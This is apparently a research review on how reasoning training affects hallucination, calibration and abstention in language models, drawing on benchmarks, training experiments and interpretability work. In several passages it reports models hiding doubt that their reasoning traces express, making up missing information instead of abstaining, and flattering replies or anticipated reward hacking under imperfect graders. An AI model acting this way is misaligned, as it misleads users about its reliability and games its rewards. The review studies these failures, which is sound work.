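OpenAI doesn't mention search when it describes PersonQA and SimpleQA in the o3 card. A model that could look up short factual answers would presumably get more than half of SimpleQA right, so these figures probably measure recall. Most of the comparisons between reasoning models and their predecessors also test recall, so they don't show whether reasoning training reduces errors in a chatbot that searches before it answers.

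Researchers can test how reasoning affects recall by giving the same model more time to reason, although this measures the effect of reasoning while answering, not the effect of training. Yu and colleagues describe a study in which more computation improved recall. In another, turning on Qwen3's thinking mode raised overall accuracy but made some correct answers wrong, and the prompts and generation settings also differed. In a third, accuracy and hallucination did not consistently rise or fall as the model reasoned for longer, partly because the extra reasoning changed how often it attempted an answer.

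### Whether the full training sequence matters

OpenAI found that o3 hallucinated more than o1, while DeepSeek reported that R1 had improved on SimpleQA. In *Are Reasoning Models More Prone to Hallucination?*, Yao, Liu and colleagues (2025) suggested that differences in training might explain these conflicting results. They grouped 12 reasoning models by training method and compared each with an earlier or non-reasoning version. The models answered 4,326 questions from SimpleQA and 17,944 from TriviaQA, an easier test of general knowledge, without passages to consult.

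| Reasoning training | Pairs of models | Change in SimpleQA accuracy (percentage points) | Change in TriviaQA accuracy (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written examples, then reinforcement learning | 4 | +0.6 to +4.7 | +2.2 to +4.0 |
| Reinforcement learning only | 3 | −3.8 to +0.6 | −29.9 to −5.6 |
| Written examples only | 5 | −5.0 to +0.1 | −16.0 to +1.7 |

The models that went through both stages improved on both tests, but most of the others got worse on at least one. Yao and colleagues concluded that the full sequence generally reduces hallucination, while either stage alone tends to increase it.

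But Yao and colleagues used released models rather than training their own, so, as they acknowledge, the data, the amount of training and the settings varied along with the sequence. Some of the pairs are also imperfect. For Qwen3-32B, they compared the same model with its reasoning mode on and off, which doesn't test training. They compared GLM-4-Z1-9B with a model already trained to follow instructions, because its developers had not released the model they had started from.

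DeepSeek's own figures count against the conclusion, because R1-Zero, which had only reinforcement learning, did as well on SimpleQA as the finished R1. Its size may help explain this. R1-Zero is far larger than the three models in Yao and colleagues' reinforcement-only group. Within that group, the model with 32 billion parameters lost 5.6 points on TriviaQA, while the two with 7 billion lost 20 and 30. With so few models, we can't separate the effect of size from other differences.

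Lower accuracy does not always mean more confident errors, either, because responses that give no answer also lower accuracy. DeepMath-Zero, one of the smaller models trained only by reinforcement learning, sometimes repeated the same thought until it ran out of space and never gave an answer. An AI judge found this kind of repetition in 17.8% of its wrong responses on SimpleQA, compared with 5.6% for GLM-4-Z1-32B, which had gone through the full training sequence.

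The training did not simply overwrite facts on a large scale. DeepMath-Zero's parameters changed by an average of only about 0.00004, yet its TriviaQA score fell 20 points. GLM-4-Z1-32B's parameters changed nearly 300 times as much, and its accuracy rose slightly. These small changes may still have affected how DeepMath-Zero retrieved facts or whether it finished its answers.

Yao and colleagues also measured calibration on TriviaQA. They asked each question ten times and took the share of matching answers as the model's confidence. The calibration error fell from 0.146 to 0.12 for GLM-4-Z1-32B but rose for the three tested models that had only one stage of reasoning training. The largest rise, 0.073, was for Qwen3-14B. Disagreement among ten answers may reveal uncertainty that none of them expresses, so these results don't show whether readers received better warnings.

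In one example, a model wrote in its reasoning trace that Freddie Keppard had founded a band called the Red Hot Peppers, but that it was not entirely confident. The answer key also listed Keppard. However, the model's final answer named Fred Hager and expressed no doubt.

*Reasoning Models Hallucinate More* (2025) contradicts the claim about the full sequence more directly. It compared several pairs of models, including DeepSeek-V3 with R1 and Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct with the reasoning model QwQ-32B. The reasoning models hallucinated much more on three benchmarks. Most of their errors came from incorrect reasoning steps, which the researchers think may result from training that rewards only the final answer.

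Yao and colleagues had found that R1 was 4.7 points more accurate than V3 on SimpleQA. Both findings may be right, partly because the measures differ. A model that abstains less can give more right answers and more wrong ones, as o3 did. In their survey of reasoning models, Hu and colleagues regard the effect of the full sequence as unresolved.

### Longer answers and missing controls

The length of an answer also affects the result. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (2025), by researchers at Meta and the University of Washington, reports that reasoning models hallucinate substantially more than ordinary models when they write long factual answers. A longer answer has more opportunities for error. If each claim has an independent 1% chance of being false, an answer with ten claims has an almost 10% chance of containing at least one error. A fair comparison therefore has to account for how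 much detail each model gives.

The Meta researchers found that training with a different reward, which also considered detail and relevance, lowered the hallucination rate by an average of 23.1 percentage points and made answers more detailed. This suggests that reasoning doesn't necessarily make a model less factual.

Yu and colleagues looked for a study that could settle whether improving reasoning harms factual reliability. Suppose researchers make one specified change to a model's training or settings. Let Δ*R* be the resulting change in reasoning ability and Δ*F* the change in factual reliability, with higher numbers better for both. The study would have to show that

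$$\Delta R > \delta_R \quad \text{and} \quad \Delta F < -\delta_F$$

where δ<sub>*R*</sub> and δ<sub>*F*</sub> are the smallest changes the researchers consider meaningful, fixed in advance. The models would also need the same starting point, test questions and graders.

Yu and colleagues reviewed 58 sources, and none met this standard. None qualified even when the requirements for fixed thresholds and statistical uncertainty were relaxed. Many studies compared complete systems, and others measured reasoning by the number of tokens without testing whether the reasoning had improved. Yu and colleagues stress that this leaves the question open and does not show that reasoning training is harmless.

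### Questions with no answer

The evidence is more consistent for questions that have no proper answer. *AbstentionBench* contains more than 35,000 such questions from 20 datasets. Some concern unknown facts, recent events or personal opinion, while others rest on a false premise or leave out essential information. For example, a user says that a vet prescribed 5 milligrams of prednisone per kilogram for a dog, and asks how much to give. A careful reply would ask for the dog's weight.

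Kirichenko and colleagues also made unanswerable versions of existing mathematics and science questions by deleting the information that came before the final question. They measured how often a model abstained when it should. An AI judge classified the responses and was right on 88% of a sample that people checked.

The models s1.1 and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B are versions of Qwen 2.5 32B Instruct and Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, respectively, with added reasoning training. Each therefore has the same original pretraining and basic design as the model it was compared with. With the added training, abstention (declining to answer) fell by 24% on average. It also fell on mathematics and science questions, the subjects in which reasoning models usually do best. When a question lacked necessary information, the reasoning models often made it up and then solved the resulting problem.

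The researchers had limited the reasoning to 4,096 tokens and then made the model give a final answer, which might have pushed it into answering before it had noticed the missing information. But when they raised s1.1's limit from 512 to 4,096 tokens, it abstained about as often on one mathematics dataset and less often on another. Results for OpenAI's o1 were mixed when the researchers varied its reasoning effort.

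The DeepSeek model was trained on reasoning generated by R1, so its result does not show the effect of reinforcement learning. To test that effect, Kirichenko and colleagues used Tülu 3, whose developers released a copy of the model after each stage of training. Supervised fine-tuning and preference training mostly made the model abstain more when it should, except on questions with missing context, where it abstained less. Reinforcement learning on mathematics problems and checkable instructions then reduced abstention. Both the 8-billion-parameter and 70-billion-parameter versions showed this pattern.

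A reasoning trace can express uncertainty even when the final answer does not. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) likewise reports that reasoning models have internal information about whether a problem is solvable but do not report this to the user. Reasoning may therefore help a model detect a faulty question without changing its reply.

Shi, Zhao and Song (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, tested the effect of training more directly. They trained four models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, each on about 40,000 competition mathematics problems, giving 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for anything else. They tested each model before and after this training, so differences between models could not explain the results.

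The researchers created the unanswerable questions by having OpenAI's o3-mini alter solvable problems. In one original problem, someone writes consecutive positive integers on a blackboard, starting with 1, and then erases one. The average of the remaining numbers is 35 and 7/17, so the erased number was 7. Removing the words "starting with 1" allows many possible answers. A model trained in the ordinary way assumed there were 18 numbers and answered 37.

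Shi and colleagues also tested models on 600 unanswerable mathematics problems written by people. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct replied "I don't know" to 30% of them before the training and 8% afterwards. Across the four models, training could reduce "I don't know" replies by more than 80%. This "hallucination tax" worsened an existing fault, since Qwen had failed to abstain on 70% of the problems even before training.

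They then repeated the training, replacing 10% of the problems with unanswerable ones for which only "I don't know" earned a reward. The table shows how often each model gave that reply on the 600 problems.

| Model | After ordinary training | After training with 10% unanswerable problems |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1% | 81% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 8% | 85% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0% | 79% |
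| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 0% | 4% |

The smallest model learned to abstain often only when about 30% of its training problems were unanswerable. When 10% of the problems were unanswerable, accuracy on solvable mathematics problems usually fell by no more than 5 points, although it fell by as much as 10 on one small test. The contrast shows that the loss of abstention depended on the problems and rewards the researchers used, and that practising mathematics does not make it unavoidable.

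It is less clear how well the models learned to judge whether a question was answerable. After the changed training, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct said "I don't know" to 99% of a set of unanswerable factual questions. But the answerable questions in the experiment were all in mathematics or physics, so a model that had started to refuse every general-knowledge question would also have received a nearly perfect score. Shi and colleagues also counted only the exact phrase "I don't know" in the required format as abstaining, so a response explaining that information was missing could be marked as a failure.

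These experiments used older models, most of them much smaller than today's leading models. Newer reasoning models can sometimes abstain very well. OpenAI's gpt-5-nano, a small reasoning model, almost never classified an invented microbe, but the test's instructions explicitly allowed "NA" as an answer. Kirichenko and colleagues also found that instructions describing when to abstain improved the performance of both ordinary and reasoning models. A good score with such instructions doesn't show how a model will behave when a user asks a faulty question without them.

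The table gives the effects separately because an improvement on one kind of question need not extend to another.

| Type of question | Effect of reasoning training | Strength of evidence | Date of main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer can be worked out | Far fewer errors | Strong, including tests of the same model before and after training | 2025 |
| Answer can be worked out, but the model gets it wrong | No clear sign that the model expresses more doubt | Weak and indirect | 2025–2026 |
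| Remembered fact, short answer, no search | Small gains in some models, losses in others | Moderate, because other parts of training also differed | 2025 |
| Remembered facts in a long answer, no search | More false claims in several models | Moderate, because the amount of detail also varies | 2025 |
| Remembered fact, with search | Unknown | Little direct evidence | 2025–2026 |
| No proper answer | More confident answers, unless training also rewards abstention | Fairly strong for older open models, weak for the newest ones | 2025 |

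## Does it matter whether the reasoning comes from people?

Outcome rewards do not encourage a model to admit doubt, whereas people sometimes say when they are stuck. Training on human reasoning might therefore reduce confident errors. But "human reasoning data" can mean at least four things. The table shows what each might contain for a mathematics problem.

| Kind of data | What it might contain | What studies have mainly measured |
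|---|---|---|
| Worked solutions | A correct solution that a person has written up neatly | Accuracy |
| Verdicts | A person's judgment of each step in a model's solution | Accuracy or, for arguments, agreement with experts |
| Choices | The answer a person picked, right or wrong | How well a model predicts people |
| Process data | A recording of someone thinking aloud, including false starts | Likeness to people |

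Few of these studies counted confident errors. An experiment with verdicts came closest, because it tested whether a model could recognise worthless arguments that sounded good.

### Worked solutions

Developers have trained models on human-written solutions for years. For the GSM8K dataset, OpenAI paid people to write school mathematics problems with step-by-step answers. Such answers show correct steps but rarely the writer's doubts and failed attempts, the same fault that Richardson and colleagues find in other finished text. Step-by-step answers are also slow to write, and developers now often use reasoning from a stronger model instead. DeepSeek used this method, called distillation, to train six smaller models on reasoning generated by its R1 model.

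Hu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Hán Dān Xué Bù (Mimicry) or Qīng Chū Yú Lán (Mastery)?*, examined what those six models had learned. On harder problems, people take longer and R1 writes longer reasoning traces. The researchers measured how closely each model's trace length followed people's response times on problems in arithmetic, logic and everyday reasoning. A correlation of 1 would be a perfect match, and R1's was 0.64. After distillation, the smaller models wrote more, but the length of their traces followed difficulty less closely. Their average correlation fell from 0.53 to 0.34, although their accuracy rose from 85.7% to 90%.

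Hu, Peng and colleagues conclude that human-like effort comes from reinforcement learning, not imitation. Their comparison does not fully separate the two, because R1 had learned from written examples as well as from practice. They also tested only model-written reasoning, so we don't know whether imitating people would have had the same effect. But their result shows that a model can copy the appearance of careful thought, and even become more accurate, without learning where care is needed.

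### Verdicts on steps

People can write worked solutions for a model to learn from, or they can point out what is wrong with the model's own attempts. The best-known collection of such judgments comes from *Let's Verify Step by Step*, a 2023 paper by Hunter Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI. They had people label the steps of model-written solutions to competition mathematics problems as good, bad or neutral, and collected about 800,000 labels. Training on judgments of each step is called process supervision.

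Lightman and colleagues used the step labels to train a reward model, which then chose the best of many solutions to each problem. It picked a correct solution for 78% of the test problems, compared with 72% for a reward model trained only on final answers. When choosing solutions to label, the researchers had favoured those that their reward model at the time rated highly but that ended in a wrong answer, which are close to confident errors. However, the system always had to return a solution, so the test could not show whether step labels would help a model decline to answer.

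Developers have since found ways to label steps without people. Luo and colleagues (cited by Mineault and colleagues) had a model finish the same partial solution many times. If many attempts from step 4 reach the right answer but none from step 5 do, step 5 probably contains a mistake. The team collected about 1.5 million labels this way. Xi and colleagues (2026, cited by Richardson and colleagues) extended step judgments to agents, scoring each action by how promising it is and how much progress it makes.

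Automatic labels are cheap, but they depend on an answer key. They can also mark a wrong step as correct, because the model may fix its mistake in the next step and still reach the right answer. Some developers avoid judging individual steps, as DeepSeek did when it trained R1-Zero. Developers have largely replaced human verdicts with automatic checks in mathematics, but people have more to contribute where there is no answer key.

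### Verdicts on arguments

*Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge*, a 2026 post, describes an experiment using critiques of arguments in subjects such as philosophy, decision theory and AI safety strategy. Experts had rated the quality of each critique from 0 to 1. The researchers trained Qwen 3.6-27B, an openly available model, to predict these ratings. The model gave a single digit from 0 to 9 without writing any reasoning first, and training taught it to give more probability to the digits nearest the expert's rating.

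The trained model beat the original on every test set, across five different ways of dividing the critiques into training and test sets. It closed about half of the gap between the original Qwen and the much stronger Claude Opus 4.8. Most of the improvement came from recognising bad critiques. One test set included 58 model-written critiques that experts had rated at 0.1 or below. The original model gave these an average score of 0.72, and it scored 29% of them at 0.9 or higher. It gave only 10% of equally poor human-written critiques a score that high. After training, it gave none of the poor critiques, human-written or model-written, a score of 0.9 or higher.

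The researchers offer two explanations that don't require the model to have become better at judging arguments. The original model may have treated fluency or confidence as a sign of quality, and training may only have taught it to rely on them less. The collection may also have exaggerated this fault, because the researchers used other AI judges to filter the model-written critiques, so the bad ones that remained were likely to be the kind that AI judges overrate.

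To test the first explanation, they reworded the critiques. The trained model kept its advantage, so it had not just memorised the original wording, although it could still be relying on a cue that survives rewording. The results were less clear on Mandarin translations, where the trained model did worse than the original on two of the five test sets. Longer training on one set removed most of the difficulty, cutting the error to about half its original level in both languages.

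The main measure of error depended on whether the model ranked critiques in the same order as the experts. Lowering every score equally would have stopped the model from giving bad critiques high scores, but it would not have improved this measure.

This is some of the best evidence that human judgment can help a model resist text that sounds better than it is. But the longer training run used experts' ratings of only 262 critiques, with no record of how the experts had reached them, so the material was not human reasoning in the usual sense. The researchers point out that writing ideal reasoning for each critique would have taken the experts far more work than rating it.

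The quality of the verdicts probably matters. In the experiments by Wen and colleagues, rewards based on hurried judgments made a model's wrong answers more convincing. Here the raters were experts, and the trained model learned only to judge text. Nobody has yet used this judge to train a model that writes arguments. If anyone does, the researchers expect reward hacking to be a major problem, and it could make the model's bad arguments more persuasive.

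### Records of what people choose

Psychology experiments record large numbers of human decisions, most of them without explanation. Marcel Binz and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 70B on more than ten million choices from 160 experiments to make a model called Centaur. Their preprint, *Centaur* (2024), reports that the model predicted people's choices better than models psychologists had designed for particular tasks. The improvement is equivalent to raising the typical probability assigned to the option a person picked from 57% to about 65%.

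When Centaur made its own choices in a task, it also tried options it knew little about about as often as people did, which many language models don't do. This could be useful, but trying an unfamiliar option in a game is different from telling a user that an answer might be wrong.

Richardson and colleagues summarise two criticisms of Centaur. Schröder and colleagues found that its match with people broke down after small changes in wording that altered what a task meant to people but not to the model. Liu and Ding removed the task instructions or made them misleading, and Centaur often still predicted the choices people had made under the real instructions. A person who didn't know the rules of a game could not play it in the same way, so Centaur may have relied instead on regularities in the sequence of choices, such as a tendency to repeat whatever won last time.

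Even the large collection of choices may not be essential. *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour* (2026) describes GeCCo, a system in which a language model that has not been fine-tuned writes psychological models as computer code. These programs predicted people's behaviour at least as well as Centaur did, and researchers can read them.

A more basic problem with using Centaur to reduce confident errors is that it is trained to predict what a person would do, not what is true. A model that predicted people perfectly would also reproduce their misjudgments.

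A model can also write its own reasoning and be graded against records of what people chose or said. Zhu, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Using Reinforcement Learning to Train Large Language Models to Explain Human Decisions*, used outcome rewards to train models to predict people's choices between risky options and explain those choices in words. Gandhi, Bhatia and Goodman (2026), in *Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue*, trained a small model to predict the next line of an everyday conversation. They compared two rewards, one based on an AI judge's score of how similar the model's reply was to the real one, and the other based on the probability the model gave to the real reply.

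The judge's scores rose steadily, but the replies became long and full of needless affirmations. Two people compared them with the human replies, without knowing which was which, and never preferred the model's. The other model had also learned to reason before replying, and they preferred its replies about half the time, up from 36.5% for the original model. Direct contact with human data clearly mattered here, because the aim was to sound like a person. But a model can improve at this without becoming more truthful, and Gandhi and colleagues did not test whether its statements were correct.

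### Imitating how people decide

If people's choices alone are not enough, a model could learn from measures of how people make them. In *Process Matters more than Output for Distinguishing Humans from Machines*, Rmus, Hardy and colleagues (2026) gave 30 short psychological tasks to 97 people and to agents built on GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5. For each task, they recorded the overall result and several measures of process, such as how often a player repeated a choice that had just won.

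On 13 tasks, the agents' results were statistically indistinguishable from people's. Given one human run and one agent run from these tasks, a program that used only the results would identify the human about 55% of the time, compared with 50% by guessing. With the process measures, it would identify the human 88% of the time.

The researchers then tried to remove the difference by fine-tuning five openly available models. They used only three tasks because they wanted to include Centaur, which can read only text. In one task, the player draws cards from decks with different risks. In another, the player works out a sorting rule that changes without warning. In the last, the player pays to uncover tiles before deciding which of two options has the higher value.

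One version of each model learned to predict people's individual choices. Another also had to match people's process measures, using the loss

$$L = L_{\text{choices}} + \lambda \sum_k w_k \left(\frac{f_k - \mu_k}{\sigma_k}\right)^2$$

Here *f*ₖ is the model's value on measure *k*, μₖ and σₖ are the mean and standard deviation among people, and λ and *w*ₖ set how much the match counts. Suppose people repeat their last choice 40% of the time on average, with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. A model that repeats it 60% of the time is two standard deviations away, so this measure adds 2² = 4 to the sum before weighting.

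The table shows how often the program took a model's run for a human one.

| Training | Same task, same measures | Same task, new measures | New task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centaur | 44% | 43% | – |
| Choices from one task | 42% | 34% | 17% |
| Choices and process measures from one task | 66% | 39% | 20% |

The extra training worked well on the measures it targeted but hardly helped on a new task. The models had learned to reproduce particular statistics without learning a more general human way of deciding. However, each model was trained on a single task, whereas Centaur was trained on 160 experiments, so training on a wider range of tasks might have generalized better.

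The process measures also only summarise behaviour. A model can repeat its choices at the human rate for reasons unrelated to human thought, so the study did not test think-aloud transcripts or the other records that Mineault and colleagues want to collect. The tile task has some connection with confident error, since it shows how much evidence a player gathers before committing to an answer. But Rmus and colleagues measured how humanlike the models were, not how truthful. Three of the four researchers also work at Proof of Human, a company that may have a commercial interest in showing that software can tell people from machines.

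### What people say while they think

Recordings of people thinking aloud are much closer to a record of judgment. Li, Kargupta and colleagues collected 1,346 of them for *Cognitive Foundations for Reasoning and Their Manifestation in LLMs* (2025). People recruited online worked through problems from a set of 30 that needed no special expertise. In one problem, a close friend takes a day or two to answer texts but is warm in person, and the solver has to work out what is going on and what to do. The researchers also ran 15 reasoning models on the same 30 problems, which produced 450 traces.

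GPT-4.1 then searched every trace for 28 elements of reasoning, such as checking a step or working backwards from a goal, and scored each as absent (0), partly present (1) or clearly present (2). The models used every element that people used. After an adjustment for length, 25 of the 28 were more common in the models' traces. Only self-awareness, which includes assessing one's own knowledge, and awareness of the context were clearly more common in people's traces.

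This difference is narrower than early reports suggested. The news site The Decoder reported that people used much more abstraction than models, based on the paper's first version, which had only 54 human recordings. The revised version has 25 times as many recordings, and in it abstraction is more common in the models' traces.

People's reasoning tended to become less coherent when they were heading for a wrong answer. Their average score for logical coherence was 1.81 in successful attempts and 1.02 in failed ones, a difference of 0.79, compared with only 0.18 for models. People also talked more about their own thinking when they failed, and some remarked that they weren't good at this type of problem. Models, by contrast, devoted 71% less of their reasoning to verifying steps in failed attempts than in successful ones.

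So recordings of human reasoning contain signs of trouble that models' traces often lack, which is probably the best argument for training models on them. A model trained this way might hesitate visibly when its reasoning was going wrong. But expressions of doubt in the recordings, like written admissions of ignorance, describe the speaker's limits, not the model's, so a model could learn to produce them at the wrong time.

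The people were also wrong more often than the models. Going by the paper's averages, about 38% of the human answers were marked correct, compared with roughly 79% of the models' answers. The marking may explain part of this difference. Where a problem had no agreed answer, the AI grader compared each response with one written by Claude Sonnet 4.5, a comparison that could favour other models. Even so, training a model on all the recordings might well make it less accurate.

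Another part of the study suggests that models may not need human data to reason more as people do. Li and colleagues found the order of steps that successful traces tended to follow and added it to the instructions. For a dilemma, for example, the model had to identify the conflicting values, list possible resolutions and work out where each would lead. This raised the strongest models' accuracy on loosely defined problems by 9.7 percentage points, but weaker models got worse. *Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models* (2026) similarly finds that models' strategies for drawing inferences become more human-like when they reason at greater length. In both cases, the models already had abilities they did not use by default.

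### Reasoning with the wrong content

The case for training on human reasoning assumes that a model benefits from the content of the reasoning. Kambhampati's group tested this assumption in *Beyond Semantics* (Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues, 2025) by training small models from scratch to find routes through mazes on a 30-by-30 grid. Each training example had a maze, a reasoning trace and a correct route. The traces came from A*, a standard search algorithm that records each square it considers and estimates the remaining distance to the goal. Because A* follows exact rules, the researchers could check automatically whether every step in a trace was valid.

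The researchers trained a second set of models on traces swapped at random between mazes. Each maze kept its correct route, but its trace described a search through a different maze. If models learn from the content of the reasoning, the swap should have ruined the training. The table shows how often the models found a valid route.

| Mazes in training | Mazes in the test | Correct traces | Swapped traces |
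|---|---|---|---|
| Without loops | Same kind | 79.9% | 83.3% |
| Without loops | Cave-like | 0.0% | 11.7% |
| With possible loops | Same kind | 56.2% | 89.1% |
| With possible loops | Cave-like | 62.1% | 95.4% |

A model trained on loop-free mazes without traces solved only 10% of new ones, so traces helped a great deal even when they belonged to other mazes. When the researchers swapped only some of the traces, accuracy first fell and then recovered as the proportion of swapped traces grew. They suggest that consistency matters more than correctness. Fine-tuning an existing model, Qwen3 8B, gave broadly similar results.

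One possible reason is that extra tokens give a model more room to compute, regardless of their content. Jacob Pfau, William Merrill and Samuel Bowman tested this in *Let's Think Dot by Dot* (2024) by training a small model to write a row of dots, instead of reasoning, before its answer. With the dots, the model could solve problems that it could not solve by answering immediately, such as finding whether any three items in a list add up to zero. However, it learned to use the dots only when its training also included written calculations for the same kind of problem, divided into independent parts.

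These experiments weaken the claim that reasoning has to be correct, let alone human, to make a model more accurate. But the traces came from a search program, and the swapped traces still had the right format and showed how a search generally proceeds. Mazes are also much simpler than the questions people ask chatbots.

The maze models also had no way to decline to answer, which is more important for understanding confident errors. A model cannot use a reasoning trace about a different maze to recognise that it is failing to solve the current one. The content of reasoning could therefore matter for recognising failure even if it matters little for finding the right answer, but neither experiment tested this.

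Valmeekam and colleagues also found that reinforcement learning can undo what a model has learned from good examples. After the initial training, they rewarded the models only for correct routes. For a model trained on correct traces from mazes with possible loops, accuracy rose from 56% to 89%, but the share of its correct routes that came with a valid trace fell from 81% to 43%. If a developer taught a model to reason as people do and then rewarded it only for right answers, the human-like reasoning might not last.

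### Recorded mistakes

Nothing in the data indicated that the swapped traces were wrong. In a 2024 sequel to their work on school mathematics problems, Ye and colleagues studied mistakes that come with corrections. This time, the program that generated the problems also inserted wrong steps into some solutions, each followed by a marker meaning "go back" and then the correct step.

Models trained on these solutions became more accurate than models trained on the same amount of error-free text. In one comparison on longer problems, accuracy rose from 78% to 94%. The models didn't learn to make more mistakes, even when the training solutions contained many. But lightweight fine-tuning on corrections did little for a model already trained on error-free solutions, which suggests that correcting errors is a separate skill models must learn early or through more extensive training.

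This supports the idea that published text loses something useful when writers remove their failed attempts. But a program generated the mistakes in this experiment, so they did not have to come from people. Every solution also ended with the right answer, so the training data had many examples of noticing an error and fixing it, but none of noticing one and giving up.

### The missing experiment

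None of these studies compares human reasoning with the alternatives under the same conditions. They use different models, amounts of training and measures of success. Companies that sell human-written training data have a commercial reason to say it is worth the price, so their claims can't replace a controlled comparison.

A better experiment would start with identical copies of one pretrained model and use the same amount of computation to train each copy in one of four ways:

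- on more ordinary text, such as articles and textbooks
- on human reasoning, including recordings of people thinking aloud and drafts with their failed attempts
- on reasoning written by another model about the same problems
- by practice with an outcome reward and no new examples of reasoning.

Each way of training would have two versions, both ending with the same short round of practice questions but with different scoring. In one, only a right answer would earn a point. In the other, "I don't know" would earn half a point, so a model would score better on average by answering only when its chance of being right was above 50%.

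The human and model-written reasoning would need to match in length, subject and share of correct answers. Otherwise, a difference might arise only because the people had made more mistakes. Researchers could also train another group of models on human recordings swapped between problems. If these models did as well as those trained on the original recordings, the benefit could not come from what people had said about each problem.

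It would be difficult to give every group the same amount of computation. Mineault and colleagues suggest 500 hours of data as a first milestone. If people talked throughout at 150 words a minute, the recordings would contain about 4.5 million words, or perhaps six million tokens. R1-Zero made more than five million attempts during its training, which even at 1,000 tokens each is about 800 times as much text. The researchers would have to train the other groups with little computation or repeat the human recordings many times. With little computation, they might miss benefits that appear only at a larger scale.

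The test should include problems a model can work out, facts it may or may not have learned, and questions with no answer. It should count right answers, confident errors, hedged guesses and abstentions separately. Unlike the test by Shi and colleagues, it should include answerable questions in every subject.

The three explanations for confident errors predict different results. If the main problem is that text leaves out how people make judgments, models trained on human reasoning should make fewer confident errors than those trained on model-written reasoning, even without credit for abstaining. If the main problem is the reward for guessing, credit for abstaining should matter more than the source of the reasoning. If practice matters most, models trained with an outcome reward should make the fewest errors on problems they can work out, but there is no particular reason to expect them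 to improve on obscure facts.

The effects of human recordings and of credit for abstaining might also depend on each other. The recordings could teach a model to recognise when it is stuck, but it might still guess if guessing earned more points than abstaining. Human reasoning would then reduce confident errors only in models that also received credit for abstaining, and researchers who left out that credit would wrongly conclude that the recordings were useless.

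## Can models tell when they are guessing, and learn to say so?

Giving a model credit for abstaining can help only if something in the model distinguishes its good answers from its guesses. Without such a signal, the model could earn credit only by declining at random or declining every question. Researchers have found several such signals, but they are imperfect, and models often answer even when a signal indicates that they should abstain.

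### Asking a model about its own answers

Much of this research goes back to *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, a 2022 Anthropic paper by Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues. They tested models with 800 million to 52 billion parameters, most of which had only been pretrained. On multiple-choice questions with lettered options, the researchers compared the probability a model gave to each letter with how often that letter was right. The largest models were well calibrated, but replacing one option with "none of the above" made both accuracy and calibration worse.

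For open questions, the researchers had the model write an answer and then asked it whether the answer was true or false. The probability it gave to "true" helped separate right answers from wrong ones, especially if the model was also shown several of its other attempts. However, models tended to rate their own answers as plausible, and their judgments were less well calibrated when the instructions contained no examples.

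Kadavath and colleagues also trained models to predict, from the question alone, how often they would answer it correctly. They called this prediction P(IK), for "I know". Models trained on trivia could partly predict which problems they would get right in arithmetic, programming and story completion, but their probabilities were poorly calibrated on these new tasks. P(IK) rose when the researchers added a relevant document to a trivia question or a hint to a mathematics problem.

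A model might make such predictions by estimating how hard a question is for anyone, without any information about what it has learned. To check this, the researchers compared two models of similar ability that had learned from different pretraining text. The models were somewhat better at predicting their own success than each other's, so the predictions seem to depend partly on something specific to each model. An estimate of general difficulty would still be a useful warning, since an obscure person's birthday is hard for almost any model.

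Models trained with human feedback looked badly calibrated at first. But on several tests the researchers could mostly correct this by changing the temperature, a setting that controls how evenly a model spreads its probabilities. This suggests that the training had distorted the models' confidence without destroying the information behind it.

### Signals inside the network

*Do I Know This Entity?* (Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) found patterns in a model's internal activity that depended on whether the model recognised the person or thing in a question. The researchers used sparse autoencoders, tools that break this activity down into patterns people can often interpret. By changing the strength of the patterns they found, they could make a model refuse questions about things it recognised, or invent details about things it didn't. They had found the patterns using a pretrained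 model, but the same patterns also affected refusals in the chat version, so chat training seems to reuse a distinction that the model had already learned.

Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes a similar mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku. By default, a group of active internal features leads the model to say it lacks information. When a question names someone familiar, such as the basketball player Michael Jordan, other features suppress this default and the model answers. The model declines to answer when asked about Michael Batkin, an unfamiliar name. When the researchers activated the "known answer" features, it said that Batkin plays chess.

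The mechanism fails when a name is familiar but the requested fact is not. The researchers asked the model for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, and it named a famous one that he did not write. Some of the "known answer" features were weakly active, and when the researchers suppressed them strongly enough, the model declined to answer. A familiarity signal that helps prevent confident errors about strangers can therefore cause them about moderately famous people. Anthropic cautions that its method captures only a fraction of the model's computation, even on short requests.

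Whether a question has an answer at all is a separate matter. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, studied this in ten openly available models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. They used questions with no definite answer, questions about passages that did not contain the answer, and multi-step questions with a necessary document missing, along with answerable questions for comparison. Before a model writes its first word, it gives every possible token a score. The researchers calculated

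$$\Delta = z_{\text{answer}} - z_{\text{abstain}}$$

where the first term is the highest score of any token that could begin an answer, and the second is the highest score of any token that could begin an abstention, such as "Unsure". A model with a Δ of zero or more leans towards answering. This matched what the models went on to do in 97.6% of cases.

If we pick one answerable and one unanswerable question at random, Δ will be higher for the answerable one about 81% of the time, averaged over the models and tests, compared with 50% by chance. So the models carry information about whether a question has an answer. Yet Δ still favoured answering on 27% of the unanswerable questions, ranging from 11% for the best model to 41% for the worst.

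To find out why, Nguyen and colleagues looked for the parts of each network that affected Δ. These made up about 5% of the parts they examined in a typical model. Those in earlier layers pushed the model towards answering, and those in later layers pushed it back towards abstaining, often too weakly to change the outcome. Strengthening the abstaining parts, even a thousandfold, left the number of unjustified answers almost unchanged. But a small program that read the activity of all these parts was 12.2 percentage points more accurate than the model at deciding whether to answer. Their activity therefore contained useful information that was lost before the model made its decision.

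This fits better with the view that models have learned to guess than with the view that they cannot tell when they are guessing. But a program that detects unanswerable questions will not catch a wrong birthday, because a question about a real person's birthday has an answer.

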